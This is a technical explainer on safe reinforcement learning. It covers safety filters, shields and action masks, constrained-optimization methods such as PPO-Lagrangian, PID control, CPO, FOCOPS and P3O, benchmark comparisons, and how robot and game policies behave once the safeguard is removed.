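| Policy | Average return |
|---|---|
| Trained and tested without rules | 327.0 |
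| Trained and tested with rules | 271.6 |
| Trained with rules, tested without them | 225.1 |

The average loss is uncertain because there were only eight runs and their results varied widely. Three runs improved under the rules, by 163 to 346 points, and the other five lost between 52 and 404. All four runs that had reached the maximum of 500 without rules got worse. The rules had nothing to do with safety, so we can't estimate from Liu's results how much a well-designed safety mask would reduce reward. The results do illustrate how an overly strict mask can prevent a policy from correcting its early habits.

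### A filter that blocks the best safe route

Training cannot recover the reward from safe actions that an overcautious filter blocks. If the filter in the two-route example also blocked the right-hand route, the policy could get a reward of at most 1, even though the constraint permits 6. Krasowski and colleagues describe the extreme case of a car that stands at the side of the road forever.

*FAITH* measured this loss in its task with an object on a line, where the best possible return under the constraint is −219.37.

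| Filter | Active during training? | Return | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Yes | −219.40 | 100% |
| Learned | Yes | −220.64 | 100% |
| Learned | No, only in the test | −230.45 | 97.52% |
| Simplified, cautious setting | Yes | −241.39 | 99.95% |

With the exact filter, the policy came within 0.03 of the optimum, as the theorem predicts. The policy lost 11.1 points when the learned filter was added only at test time, and training with that filter recovered about 9.8 of them. The policy trained with the simplified filter still lost 22 points. On this task, training with a poor filter lost about twice as many points as adding a good one after training.

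The simplified filter ignores the object's limited ability to brake. In its standard form, such a filter caps the speed at a fixed multiple of the distance to the boundary. The cautious setting uses a multiple of 0.5, so at a distance of 0.5 it permits a speed of 0.25, although the object could stop in time from a speed of 1. A multiple of 3 would permit a speed of 1.5, which is too fast for the object to stop in time. The researchers also tested that setting, and none of the runs were safe.

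*FAITH* builds its own filter from three neural networks. The first estimates the worst harm that will follow an action if the system behaves as safely as possible afterwards. The second learns to choose the least harmful action, and the first uses those choices to look ahead. The third is the filter itself, which learns to change the policy's proposed actions as little as possible while keeping the predicted harm below a limit. If no action meets the limit, the filter moves towards the least harmful one. A separate policy learns the task with this filter switched on, using only the ordinary reward.

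This policy came close to the optimum without any penalty for corrections. Aliasing probably did little damage because the reward is highest when the object travels outwards and brakes at the last moment. The best action at that point is at the edge of the allowed range, and the filter moves forbidden actions to that same edge.

In the circling-car task, a new policy trained through the finished filter earned 18.46, while the policy trained alongside the filter earned 19.20, a difference well within the variation between runs. Engineers could therefore build a filter once and train several policies through it. The theorem supports this, since a perfect filter depends on how the system moves and what counts as failure, but not on the reward.

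On the walking humanoid, FAITH was safe in 99.95% of runs and had a return of 2,365, or 97% of the unfiltered policy's. The simple filter with the same safety rate had a return of 2,182, but its policy had trained without it, so the comparison doesn't show how much of FAITH's higher return came from its filter and how much from training with it.

When the researchers also pushed the robot at the start of each run, FAITH was slightly safer than the best simple filter (safe in 85.45% of runs, compared with 84.52%) but had a much lower return (80.0, compared with 115.5). Its return was lower because the robot would fall away from the protected area when it could not both stay upright and keep clear of the area.

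### When the theorem's conditions hold

Small problems with known rules come closest to meeting the conditions. Pranger and Könighofer provide a set of grid worlds in which a program derives the shield's model from the simulator's description, so the model matches the simulator. In one, the policy has to reach a goal while another figure patrols a fixed route. The policy quickly learned to reach the goal with a shield that permitted no risk, but without the shield the figure kept catching it and the reward stayed low.

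Even this shield may not be perfect in the theorem's sense. It assumes the patrolling figure could move in the worst possible way, so it may block cells the figure never visits.

Another of their worlds has a slippery floor beside lava, and the researchers tested shields that permitted a risk of 1% or 0.1%. The theorem covers only a complete ban, so it does not apply to either shield. Both policies earned high rewards early in training, but the researchers did not measure how much return the policies gave up by keeping away from the lava. The method has to list every state, which limits it to small problems.

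For robots and vehicles, engineers usually have to approximate the filter. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* notes that the standard exact calculation becomes impractical beyond about six continuous state variables, but the car in its experiments had 40 inputs in one task and 72 in the other. The car's neural-network filter missed some dangers. Its simulation filter accepted an action only if one particular fallback policy could then bring the car to a safe stop within 100 steps, so it could reject actions that another manoeuvre would have made safe. The filtered car still received at least as much reward as the unfiltered one, which suggests that a filter can be somewhat too cautious without visibly reducing reward.

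The condition that nothing changes over time also fails if the filter learns alongside the policy. FAITH limits this problem by keeping the filter fixed during each policy update, but it claims no guarantee for the finished controller.

An engineer who already has a good safe policy, or recordings of a skilled human operator, can check whether a filter is too cautious by counting how often it would override the policy's or operator's actions. If it would often override safe actions, that is a reason to improve the filter before training further.

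## How do methods that put the constraint in the training objective compare?

With a constrained objective, the training algorithm runs the current policy, measures its average cost, compares that cost with the limit d and adjusts the policy. The established methods differ mainly in how they weigh cost against return at each update. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) write out the updates of ten such methods in a common notation in *CSPO*. Examples with small numbers are enough to explain the most common ones.

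### Fixed penalties

The simplest method maximises J(π) − w J_c(π), where w is a penalty weight that the designer chooses. The drone's short route earns 10 with a 5% collision rate, and its long route earns 8 with no collisions. Under a collision limit of 1%, the best policy takes the short route 20% of the time and earns 8.4 on average.

Under the penalty, the short route is worth 10 − 0.05w and the long route 8. If w is below 40, training favours the short route on every flight and breaks the limit. If w is above 40, training favours the long route on every flight and gives up 0.4 of the attainable return. At exactly 40 the routes are equally good, so training doesn't favour the permitted mixture over any other.

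*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) shows how sensitive training is to this weight. The benchmark has six tasks in the engine of the video game Doom, and the policy sees only first-person images. In one task, the policy collects health items, and the cost is the number of harmful items it picks up. With a weight of 0.5, the policy earned a reward of 57.0 at a cost of 23.1. With a weight of 1, it earned 18.3 at a cost of 6.0. With a weight of 2, it stopped collecting anything.

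A fixed penalty can still do well. In another of these tasks, the player must climb down a cave, and falls incur cost. With a penalty weight of 1, the policy achieved a return of 237.7 at a cost of 0.7, the highest return of any method that met the limit. Climbing carefully down a staircase reaches the same depth as leaping, so safety and reward hardly conflict in this task.

### Lagrangian methods and PID control

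Lagrangian methods let training adjust the weight, the Lagrange multiplier λ. PPO-Lagrangian combines this idea with PPO, a learning algorithm that keeps each change to the policy small. One round of training has three steps:

1. Run the current policy and measure its average cost J_c.
2. Replace λ with λ + η(J_c − d), or with zero if the result is negative. The step size η is a fixed number.
3. Train the policy for a while on J − λJ_c.

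Belouadah and colleagues used a cost limit of 25, a starting multiplier of 0.001 and a step size of 0.035. If the first measured cost is 45, the new multiplier is 0.001 + 0.035 × (45 − 25) = 0.701.

The next cost depends on how the policy responds to λ. Suppose that reward and penalty balance when λ is 1, and that a round of training lowers the cost by 10 for each unit λ is above 1 and raises it by 10 for each unit below. The second cost is then 45 + 10 × (1 − 0.701) = 48.0, and λ rises to 0.701 + 0.035 × 23.0 = 1.506. The third cost is 48.0 − 5.1 = 42.9, which raises λ to 2.133. The middle columns of the table continue this calculation.

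| Round | Cost, Lagrangian | New multiplier | Cost, with proportional term | New multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.0 | 0.70 | 45.0 | 1.70 |
| 2 | 48.0 | 1.51 | 38.0 | 1.81 |
| 3 | 42.9 | 2.13 | 29.9 | 1.58 |
| 4 | 31.6 | 2.36 | 24.2 | 1.26 |
| 5 | 18.0 | 2.12 | 21.6 | 1.01 |
| 6 | 6.8 | 1.48 | 21.5 | 0.88 |
| 7 | 2.0 | 0.67 | 22.7 | 0.86 |
| 8 | 5.2 | 0 | 24.1 | 0.90 |

The cost first falls below 25 in round 5. By then the multiplier has grown over four rounds of violations and is still more than twice its balanced value, so training keeps reducing the cost until it reaches 2.0. At that point the policy is far more cautious than the limit requires and loses return. The multiplier then drops to zero, and the cost rises above 25 again in round 10.

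PID control, a standard technique from engineering, reduces these swings. It sets the multiplier to

λ = K_P e + K_I (sum of e over all rounds so far) + K_D (rise in e since the last round),

where e is the current excess J_c − d and the three K values are constants. The last term counts only if the cost is rising, and λ again cannot be negative. The ordinary Lagrangian update uses only the sum. The last two columns of the table add a proportional term with K_P = 0.05. The multiplier then reacts to the current cost as well as to past violations, and the cost never falls below 21.

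Measurements by Belouadah and colleagues agree with this. They counted the training epochs (20,000 steps each) that each method needed to bring its cost back under the limit after a violation. For a simulated two-legged runner, PPO-Lagrangian needed 26.3 epochs on average and PID control needed 9.3. PID control recovered faster on seven of their nine tasks.

### Choosing a step that respects the limit

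CPO solves a new constrained optimization problem at each update instead of carrying a multiplier over from the previous round. It looks for the change to the policy's parameters that increases return the most while keeping the predicted cost within the limit. The change must also stay within a *trust region*, meaning it can alter the action probabilities only slightly. To make the problem solvable, CPO treats return and cost as linear functions of the parameters within that region.

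Suppose a policy has two parameters, x and y, and the trust region allows a step of length 1. Return rises by 3 per unit of x and by 4 per unit of y, while cost rises by 10 per unit of y. The current cost is 23 and the limit is 25. Without the cost limit, the best step is 0.6 in x and 0.8 in y, which raises return by 5 but also raises the cost to 31. CPO can increase y by only 0.2, so it increases x by as much as the trust region still allows, which is 0.98. Return rises by 3.74 and the cost ends at 25.

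If the current cost were 40, no step of length 1 could bring it down to 25. CPO would then ignore the reward and lower y by 1, which reduces the cost to 30.

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) requires a lot of computation for large networks, and the real cost can differ from its linear prediction. In tests by Belouadah and colleagues, CPO finished above the cost limit on at least four of nine tasks.

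FOCOPS, short for First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space, replaces this calculation with two simpler steps. It first works out what the best new action probabilities would be if the network could represent any policy:

π*(a|s) is proportional to π(a|s) × exp[(A(s,a) − ν A_c(s,a)) / T].

Here A is the advantage in reward, A_c is the advantage in cost, ν is a multiplier on cost, and T controls how far the policy moves. FOCOPS then adjusts the network to match π* as closely as possible.

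In the cell beside the building, the drone's policy gives north a probability of 0.7, east 0.2 and west 0.1. In the same order, the reward advantages are 1, −2 and −3, and the cost advantages are 3, −7 and −7. With ν = 0.5 and T = 1, the exponents are −0.5 for north, 1.5 for east and 0.5 for west. After one update and rescaling, the probabilities are 0.29 for north, 0.60 for east and 0.11 for west, so east is now the most likely action but north is still possible.

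### Charging only for the excess

P3O, short for Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization, returns to a penalty but applies it only to cost above the limit. In simplified form, it maximises

J(π) − κ max(0, J_c(π) − d),

where κ is the penalty weight. With κ = 60, a drone that always takes the short route is worth 10 − 60 × (0.05 − 0.01) = 7.6. One that always takes the long route is worth 8. One that takes the short route on a fifth of its flights pays no penalty and is worth 8.4, so P3O favours the best permitted policy. An ordinary penalty of 60 per collision would favour the long route.

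This is an *exact penalty*. The constrained optimum is also optimal under the penalty if κ is at least 40, the balancing multiplier in this example. With κ = 20, always taking the short route would be worth 9.2, and the drone would break the limit. Designers rarely know in advance how high κ must be, and a very high κ amplifies errors in the estimated gradient.

*CSPO* adds a temporary correction to a Lagrangian method. While the cost J_c exceeds the limit d, it increases the multiplier by α(J_c − d)/‖g‖², where g is the gradient of the cost and α is a number between 0 and 1. If the cost is 10 too high and α is 0.3, the correction is 3 when the gradient has length 1, and 0.12 when it has length 5. In both cases, the correction is meant to remove 30% of the excess. Because the correction is smaller when the gradient is steeper, the method is less likely to overshoot.

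### Which methods stay within the limit?

The largest comparison of these methods favours PPO-Lagrangian on safety but not on return. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) tested seven methods and ordinary PPO on eight simulated robot tasks, each at three levels of difficulty, for a total of 24 settings. It trained each policy for 500 million steps, repeated the training ten times, and counted a method as safe in a setting if its average cost was below 25.

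The table also counts the settings in which the reported cost was at most 27.5, which is 10% above the limit. CRPO improves return while the cost is within the limit and otherwise reduces cost. Sauté adds the remaining cost budget to the state so the policy can take it into account.

| Method | Settings with cost below 25 | Settings with cost up to 27.5 | Settings with the highest safe return |
|---|---|---|---|
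| PPO-Lagrangian | 23 | 24 | 2 |
| FOCOPS | 20 | 23 | 6 |
| PID control | 19 | 24 | 1 |
| P3O | 17 | 22 | 8 |
| CRPO | 14 | 21 | 3 |
| Fixed penalty | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| Sauté | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| PPO without constraint | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The strict threshold exaggerates the differences in safety between the first five methods. PID control exceeded the limit in five settings, but never by more than 1.5, so it does as well as PPO-Lagrangian when the tolerance is applied. The fixed penalty fails much more clearly. In one task, a robot pushes a block towards a goal while avoiding hazards, and at the hardest level the policy trained with the penalty reached a cost of 418.

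A low cost can also mean that the robot achieves very little. In the easiest version of a task where a six-legged robot must walk with two feet off the ground, FOCOPS and PPO-Lagrangian both count as safe, but FOCOPS got a reward of 0.4 at a cost of 1.6, while PPO-Lagrangian got 15.5 at a cost of 9.6.

PID control performs best on HASARD. The table gives returns in the easiest version of each task, with costs in brackets. PID costs settle near 50 in the first three tasks and near 5 in the others, which suggests that the cost limits are about 50 and 5.

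| Task | PPO without constraint | PPO-Lagrangian | PID control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver weapons without overloading | 9.68 (109.30) | 7.51 (52.41) | 8.99 (49.79) |
| Collect items without touching lava | 51.64 (172.93) | 42.40 (52.00) | 45.23 (50.53) |
| Climb down a cave without falling | 243.42 (475.62) | 147.24 (44.96) | 231.53 (43.91) |
| Collect health items, avoid harmful ones | 50.78 (52.44) | 36.37 (5.25) | 38.19 (4.90) |
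| Hit moving targets, spare bystanders | 78.61 (41.06) | 29.09 (5.61) | 43.27 (5.03) |
| Blow up barrels, spare bystanders | 29.67 (14.28) | 21.49 (5.62) | 26.51 (5.25) |

PID control earned more reward than PPO-Lagrangian at a lower cost in all six tasks. Tomilin and colleagues attribute PPO-Lagrangian's small violations on HASARD to the constant adjustment of the multiplier, as in the worked example. PID control kept 95% of the unconstrained return at 9% of the cost in the cave task, but only 55% of the return when the policy had to hit moving targets without harming bystanders, so the loss of return depends heavily on the task.

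In a third set of results, neither method is clearly ahead. Belouadah and colleagues trained policies on nine tasks from Safety Gymnasium for 10 million steps, with five training runs per method and a cost limit of 25. In the first five tasks, a robot moves forward under a speed limit. In the other four, a simple robot or a car presses buttons or drives to goals among hazards. The table again gives the return first and the cost in brackets.

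| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | PID control | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,134 (24.3) | 3,190 (25.3) | 3,232 (24.5) |
| Humanoid | 6,415 (25.5) | 6,417 (26.4) | 6,497 (18.0) |
| HalfCheetah | 1,841 (24.6) | 2,798 (24.2) | 2,008 (15.5) |
| Hopper | 607 (22.6) | 1,579 (21.4) | 1,692 (7.1) |
| Swimmer | 64.3 (30.5) | 67.1 (24.7) | 91.4 (4.8) |
| Car, buttons | 0.52 (25.8) | −1.36 (32.7) | 0.70 (23.4) |
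| Car, goals | 27.70 (26.8) | 6.23 (24.6) | 27.11 (24.0) |
| Point robot, buttons | 9.05 (24.1) | 1.39 (24.0) | 10.15 (24.4) |
| Point robot, goals | 21.78 (22.0) | 6.36 (25.1) | 23.79 (23.7) |

PPO-Lagrangian and PID control each met the limit on five of nine tasks. PID control's return was at least as high as PPO-Lagrangian's on all five speed-limited tasks and far lower on the other four. On HalfCheetah, FOCOPS did better than all three, with a return of 2,871 at a cost of 20.3.

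CSPO met every limit and had the highest safe return of the three methods on eight tasks. However, its developers chose one value of α for the speed-limited tasks and another for the rest, while the other methods used the same settings throughout. Some of the leads are small compared with the uncertainty. On Swimmer, for example, the return was 91.4 ± 56.3.

### Which methods earn the most?

On CRAX, the best method depends on the type of task. The table shows five of the 24 settings, again with costs in brackets.

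| Task and level | PPO without constraint | PPO-Lagrangian | PID control | P3O | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to goals among hazards, hardest | 25.7 (192.7) | 7.0 (18.8) | 8.6 (26.0) | 56.0 (23.5) | 63.6 (26.6) |
| Push a block among hazards, hardest | 49.5 (461.3) | 5.8 (24.9) | 5.9 (24.5) | 13.9 (25.6) | 40.8 (24.3) |
| Reach a target with a robot arm, hardest | 206.2 (105.6) | 18.5 (23.1) | 42.7 (23.6) | 47.5 (20.8) | 125.4 (24.2) |
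| Walk without stepping on hazards, easiest | 8,262 (15.0) | 8,974 (16.6) | 4,633 (12.6) | 9,137 (16.2) | 877 (6.2) |
| Walk under a speed limit, middle level | 5,966 (1,244.7) | 1,594 (13.9) | 1,259 (9.0) | 1,786 (18.1) | 120 (3.3) |

FOCOPS performs well when a robot has to navigate around hazards or reach a target, but poorly when it has to walk. In the block-pushing task, it kept 82% of the unconstrained return, compared with 12% for PPO-Lagrangian, and cut the cost by 95%. In the easiest walking task, its return was less than a tenth of PPO-Lagrangian's.

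These figures don't measure how much the constraint reduces return. In the first task, P3O and FOCOPS earned more than twice the return of unconstrained PPO. A constraint cannot raise the best achievable return, so PPO must have missed much better policies. In the easiest walking task, even PPO stayed below the cost limit, so the differences between methods there reflect how well each one learned to walk.

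Much of PPO-Lagrangian's disadvantage also disappears with better settings. Tomilin and colleagues varied one setting at a time in the easiest versions of three CRAX tasks. PPO's clip parameter limits how far one update can change an action's probability. Reducing it from 0.3 to 0.1 raised PPO-Lagrangian's return in the block-pushing task from 25.3 to 81.2, with a safety cost of 24.9. FOCOPS earned 50.3 with its standard settings and 71.2 with the best setting they tried.

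In the robot-arm task, more random exploration raised PPO-Lagrangian's return from 38.0 to 117.3, compared with 112.9 for standard FOCOPS. Changing the multiplier's step size had a much smaller effect. The low returns in the main comparison therefore came partly from PPO's settings and not from the Lagrangian method. These tests used only three training runs per setting and did not cover the harder levels. In HASARD, which already used the lower clip value, PPO-Lagrangian still earned less than PID control.

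Results vary between training runs, so close rankings are unreliable. With ten runs, the 95% confidence interval on CRAX was about 5% either side of the average in the easiest tasks and about 30% in the hardest. With five runs, the number used for HASARD and Safety Gymnasium, the interval on CRAX averaged 22%. A few runs can also agree by chance, which makes a result look more certain than it is.

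### Violations during training

A finished policy's cost does not include the violations that happened while it was learning. On CRAX, PID control violated the limit less than PPO-Lagrangian in every task where either violated it. P3O learned faster than both in five of the eight easiest settings, but in every task except one it had the largest total violations of the four methods Tomilin and colleagues compared. In the humanoid task with a speed limit, P3O's cost during training exceeded the cost limit by more than 25 on average, although the finished policy was safe.

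The starting value of the penalty weight κ may explain part of this. The CRAX version of P3O starts with κ = 0.01 and raises it by 10% after each update with a violation. It takes 49 such updates for κ to pass 1, and until then the objective penalizes violations only lightly.

### What a limit on average cost permits

A policy with no cost in 19 of 20 episodes and a cost of 480 in the other has an average cost of 24, so it would count as safe on CRAX. The benchmark also averages over separately trained policies, so two policies with average costs of 8 and 40 would pass together, although the second would fail on its own.

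According to *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026), this kind of limit is often inappropriate for highly safety-critical uses. A filter can enforce a stricter limit, but CRAX, HASARD and the Safety Gymnasium comparison don't include a filter. Their figures for PPO without a constraint can't stand in for a filtered policy's results, because the unconstrained policy earns part of its return through actions that a filter would block.

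### Very small limits

Tighter limits make constrained training harder. On CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 15, 25 and 35. Lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced the return by much more than raising it to 35 increased it.

HASARD also has versions that allow no safety violations, where committing one ends the episode or wipes out most of the player's progress. In the easiest of these, PPO-Lagrangian earned almost nothing in five of six tasks. In the health-item task, for example, its return was 0.01, compared with 36.37 under the usual limit. Tomilin and colleagues explain that the severe penalty for exploring made the policy too cautious to learn the task. The exception was the cave, where PPO-Lagrangian learned to climb down almost without falling and earned 194.4. Ordinary PPO jumped, which ended the episode, and earned 38.4.

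*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) compared constrained objectives directly with a shield under small limits. The shield, a filter in the loop, gives the system a risk budget and adds the remaining budget to the state to keep small risks from adding up over many steps.

Suppose the system's probability of reaching an unsafe state must not exceed 0.1, and one action carries exactly that risk. If the system takes that action and stays safe, its remaining risk budget must be zero, because 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1. From then on, the shield permits only actions that carry no risk. If an action can lead to several safe states, the policy also learns how to divide the remaining budget among them. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy trained this way stays within the limit, even during training. If the shield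 uses the exact lowest achievable risk in each state, the best policy it permits is also the best safe policy.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shield with PPO on a data-streaming problem, four grid worlds and a simplified Pac-Man game, with permitted risks from 0.1% to 5%. The shielded policy stayed safe throughout, and in the grid worlds it reached or nearly reached the maximum return of 1. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian seemed to learn the constraint but earned clearly less in every environment. The researchers suggest that these methods converge slowly when the safety requirement is very restrictive.

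Longer training might have narrowed the gap. Training lasted 25,000 to 500,000 steps, compared with 10 million for the Safety Gymnasium tasks, although most of the environments in this experiment are much simpler. In the driving tasks from *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, CPO also started with low returns and caught up later. The shield had another advantage because the researchers computed it from the known rules of each environment, while CPO and PPO-Lagrangian had to discover the dangerous states by trial and error. The experiment therefore supports enforcing small limits with a shield when designers know what is dangerous, but it doesn't separate the benefit of enforcement from the benefit of that knowledge.

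*RECREG*, by Goodall and Belardinelli, extends shielding to environments whose rules are unknown. It trains one policy for the task and a second, backup policy that minimises the chance of a violation. Before each step, RECREG estimates the risk of taking the proposed action and then following the backup policy. If the risk is too high, the backup policy acts instead. The method can estimate this risk from a known model, from a model learned from data, or directly from experience. The safety guarantee depends on the accuracy of the estimate.

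One way to set the threshold in RECREG is to divide the total permitted risk equally among the steps of an episode. This is simple but can block useful actions. With a permitted risk of 5% over 100 steps, each step gets 0.05%, so the filter always blocks an action with a 1% risk, even though the system could take five such actions and stay within the total.

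## What does each policy do when the safeguard is removed?

Two systems that behave equally safely in every test with a filter on can behave completely differently once it is off. A policy that was filtered only after training predictably returns to the forbidden behaviour at its old rate, because the filter never changed the policy. A policy from constrained training had no filter, so its safety measurements already describe how it behaves alone. Policies trained with a filter on are harder to predict. In experiments, they range from almost perfectly safe to unsafe in nearly every episode once the filter is removed.

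In the two-route example, a learner trained with the filter on goes right, and removing the filter changes nothing while it keeps going right. On the left, the filter replaced the forbidden action with the allowed one during training, so the learner earned 1 whichever it proposed and had no incentive to avoid the forbidden one. If a disturbance later pushes the unfiltered system to the left, it may well take the forbidden action.

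*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* treats it as an advantage that the task policy need not account for safety, because the filter enforces it. The paper's guarantee therefore covers the policy and filter together, but not the policy alone.

### Policies trained behind a mask

A masked action never receives a corrective gradient. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) illustrates this with a policy that gives four actions a score of 1 each, and therefore equal probabilities of 0.25. The policy takes the first action and receives a reward of 1. Without a mask, the gradient is 0.75 for the first score and −0.25 for each of the others. If a mask rules out the third action, the gradient is 0.67 for the first score, −0.33 for the second and fourth, and zero for the third.

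After one update with a step size of 1, the scores are 1.67, 0.67, 1 and 0.67. Without the mask, the forbidden third action would have a probability of 0.23, compared with 0.16 for each of the two allowed actions that the policy didn't take. In a neural network, the score of a masked action can still drift because the scores depend on shared parameters, but no feedback pushes it in the right direction.

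In *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) measured how removing a mask affects policies in computer games. The mask blocks actions that cannot work in the current state, such as opening a door when none is nearby. In a game called Corridor-5, policies trained with the mask scored 0.9 to 1.0 with it and 0.1 to 0.3 without it.

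Training without a mask causes a different problem, called *valid-action suppression*. In Craftax, a larger game with 43 actions, the player can descend only at a staircase. Everywhere else the action is useless, so training lowers its probability. Because the parameters are shared across states, the probability also falls at staircases the player has not reached yet. At staircases, the probability of descending fell from about 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames. It recovered only after the player had reached staircases often enough to relearn the action's value.

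A mask prevents this suppression, but it leaves the network with no signal for telling valid actions from invalid ones. Zabounidis and colleagues therefore also trained the network to predict which actions are valid. At deployment, these predictions can replace the true mask. The table shows returns in Craftax for the largest of their three network designs.

| Training | True mask available in the test | True mask unavailable |
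|---|---|---|
| No mask | 43.9 | 43.9 |
| Mask | 45.6 | −0.9 |
| Mask and validity prediction | 48.8 | 43.2, using the predicted mask |

Validity prediction earned almost as much return as unmasked training, but its 43.2 is 11% below what the same policy earned with the true mask. The version in the table was trained with more weight on the prediction errors that would change the policy's behaviour most. A version without this weighting earned only 21.2 with its predicted mask. In both versions the system now predicts the mask itself, but the policy still runs behind it and hasn't become safe without one.

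Huang and Ontañón found a milder effect in 2020. Their policies controlled a worker that harvests resources in a simple strategy game. With the mask, they earned a return of 40 on every map. Without it, they earned 33.5 on the smallest map, 25.9 on the next and about 17 on the two largest, which is between 43% and 84% of their return with the mask.

Two differences probably explain why these policies did better without their mask. The mask covered only the choice of which unit acts and which unit it attacks, so the policy had to learn the rest of each command from ordinary feedback. Mistakes also did little harm. On the largest map, the policy tried to command a non-existent unit about 150 times in a game of at most 200 steps, but each attempt only wasted a step. If the same mistakes had been collisions, keeping 43% of the return would not have made the policy safe. In the CartPole study,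 where the mask enforced patterns from the policy's own past behavior, removing it also lowered the average return.

### Switching off a shield

Some shielded policies stay almost safe after the shield is removed. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) trained policies for 5,000 episodes on six grid tasks in which the system sees only part of its surroundings. In two of the four set-ups, they kept the shield on for the first 1,000 episodes, then either switched it off at once or applied it with a gradually falling probability. The table shows the number of violations, averaged over the six tasks.

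| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| Never on | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |

After the shield was removed suddenly, the policies still committed about half as many violations as policies that never had one. The paper's abstract describes the policies as remaining safe once the shield is off, which is roughly true only when it is removed gradually.

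Carr and colleagues explain that removing the shield gradually lets some unsafe actions through, so the policy receives negative rewards for them and learns not to rely on the shield. But the policies that lost the shield suddenly also received negative rewards, for 4,000 episodes, and ended up much less safe, so the gradual change itself must have helped. Perhaps a shield that still works most of the time lets the policy correct a few mistakes while it keeps completing the task.

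Penalties for blocked actions are a weaker substitute for this experience. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) trained policies to play a two-player version of Snake. Two of their shields subtracted 100 points for every action they blocked. The strict one blocked any action with more than a 1% risk of a collision in the near future, and the other blocked only actions with a risk above 50%. After training, each policy played 1,000 games with a strict shield and 1,000 without one.

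| Training | Wins with shield | Wins without shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 913 | 870 |
| Strict shield, no penalty | 906 | 698 |
| Strict shield, penalty | 919 | 776 |
| Permissive shield, penalty | 925 | 741 |

The policy that had never trained with a shield did best without one, because it had learned from its own collisions. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty was less informative because it applied to actions that might cause a crash several moves later, rather than to the move that causes it. With the shield on, the four policies performed almost identically, so testing them only that way would not have revealed the difference.

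*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) reports a much larger failure. Three simulated robots trained with SAC to cross an arena with four obstacles, while a filter prevented every collision. When the researchers removed the filter, all the robots still reached their goals, but at least one hit something in 98.3% of episodes.

Gadipudi and colleagues identify two causes. One is action aliasing: an unsafe proposal got credit for the safe action that the filter executed in its place. The other is missing experience, because the filter kept the robots out of the near-collision states where they most needed it. A version that learned only from executed actions, and so avoided the aliasing, collided in 8.0% of episodes. When tested with 16 robots instead of three, both policies had collisions in every episode, since training had never included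 such crowded situations.

### Training a policy to be safe alone

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy trained behind a filter may rely on it, and lists ways to include information from the filter in the learning objective. The most obvious is to penalise the size of each correction. This isn't always enough. In drone experiments by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, all versions of the policy violated constraints once the filter was removed.

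Sun, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learn With Imagination*, instead charge the policy for the danger its action would have caused without the filter. They give each state a danger score φ, which is zero or less when the state is safe. At each step, a simulator predicts the next state for the proposed action a and for the corrected action a*. The *imaginary cost* is

φ(next state after a) − φ(next state after a*).

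If the drone's proposed action would raise the score to 0.3 and the corrected action leads to a score of 0, the imaginary cost is 0.3, even though the drone never enters a dangerous state. The size of the correction can be a misleading measure of the danger avoided, because near a wall a slight change of steering may prevent a serious crash.

Training then maximises return subject to a limit of zero on the highest imaginary cost in each episode. Sun and colleagues prove that, in an environment without randomness, removing the filter does not change a run with no imaginary cost, because the filter never had to change an action on that run. The proof requires zero cost on every run, but the algorithm controls only an average.

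In simulated navigation tasks, the resulting policies had almost no violations when tested without the filter. In a direct comparison on one task, imaginary cost led to fewer violations than a cost based on the size of the correction. The method needs a simulator only during training, to predict the effect of actions the system never takes.

Gadipudi and colleagues use *filter distillation*, which trains the policy to imitate the filter. Their program generates states in which robots are about to hit something and computes how the filter would correct a simple controller's action in each one. The policy then learns to produce the corrected action itself. No robot has to enter these states, so training remains free of collisions.

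| Training | Collisions with 3 robots | Collisions with 16 robots |
|---|---|---|
| SAC with filter | 98.3% | 100% |
| Learning from executed actions | 8.0% | 100% |
| SAC with filter, plus distillation | 0% | 13.0% |
| Executed actions, plus distillation | 0% | 7.0% |
| Distillation only | 0% | 2.0% |

Distillation made the largest difference by far. Distillation alone was also the safest method with 16 robots, but only 92.6% of the robots reached their goals, compared with 99.6% when the policy also learned from reward. When each robot sensed only its surroundings, the full method had no collisions in 1,800 unfiltered episodes across six settings with one or three robots. Policies given a view of the whole arena had collisions in 7% to 8% of episodes in the most crowded settings.

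Small imitation errors need not add up to a collision. Let h be a robot's distance from the edge of a safety margin around an obstacle. The filter lets the robot approach at a speed of at most αh, where α is a constant, so the robot must slow down as it gets closer. If the unfiltered policy exceeds this speed by at most ν, h can shrink no faster than αh + ν. That limit reaches zero at h = −ν/α, so the robot never goes further than ν/α into the margin. With α = 2 per second and ν = 0.1 metres per second, it can intrude by at most 5 centimetres. This bound applies to robots that control their speed directly, and only if the excess speed stays within ν in every state the robot visits.

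*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) combines a filter during training with a reward for keeping clear of danger. A humanoid robot trained this way avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter. When Gadipudi and colleagues applied the method to three robots that control their acceleration, 23% to 67% of unfiltered episodes had collisions. They used SAC, whereas Yang and colleagues used PPO, so the learning algorithm may account for part of the difference.

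### Does a penalty teach a norm or a price?

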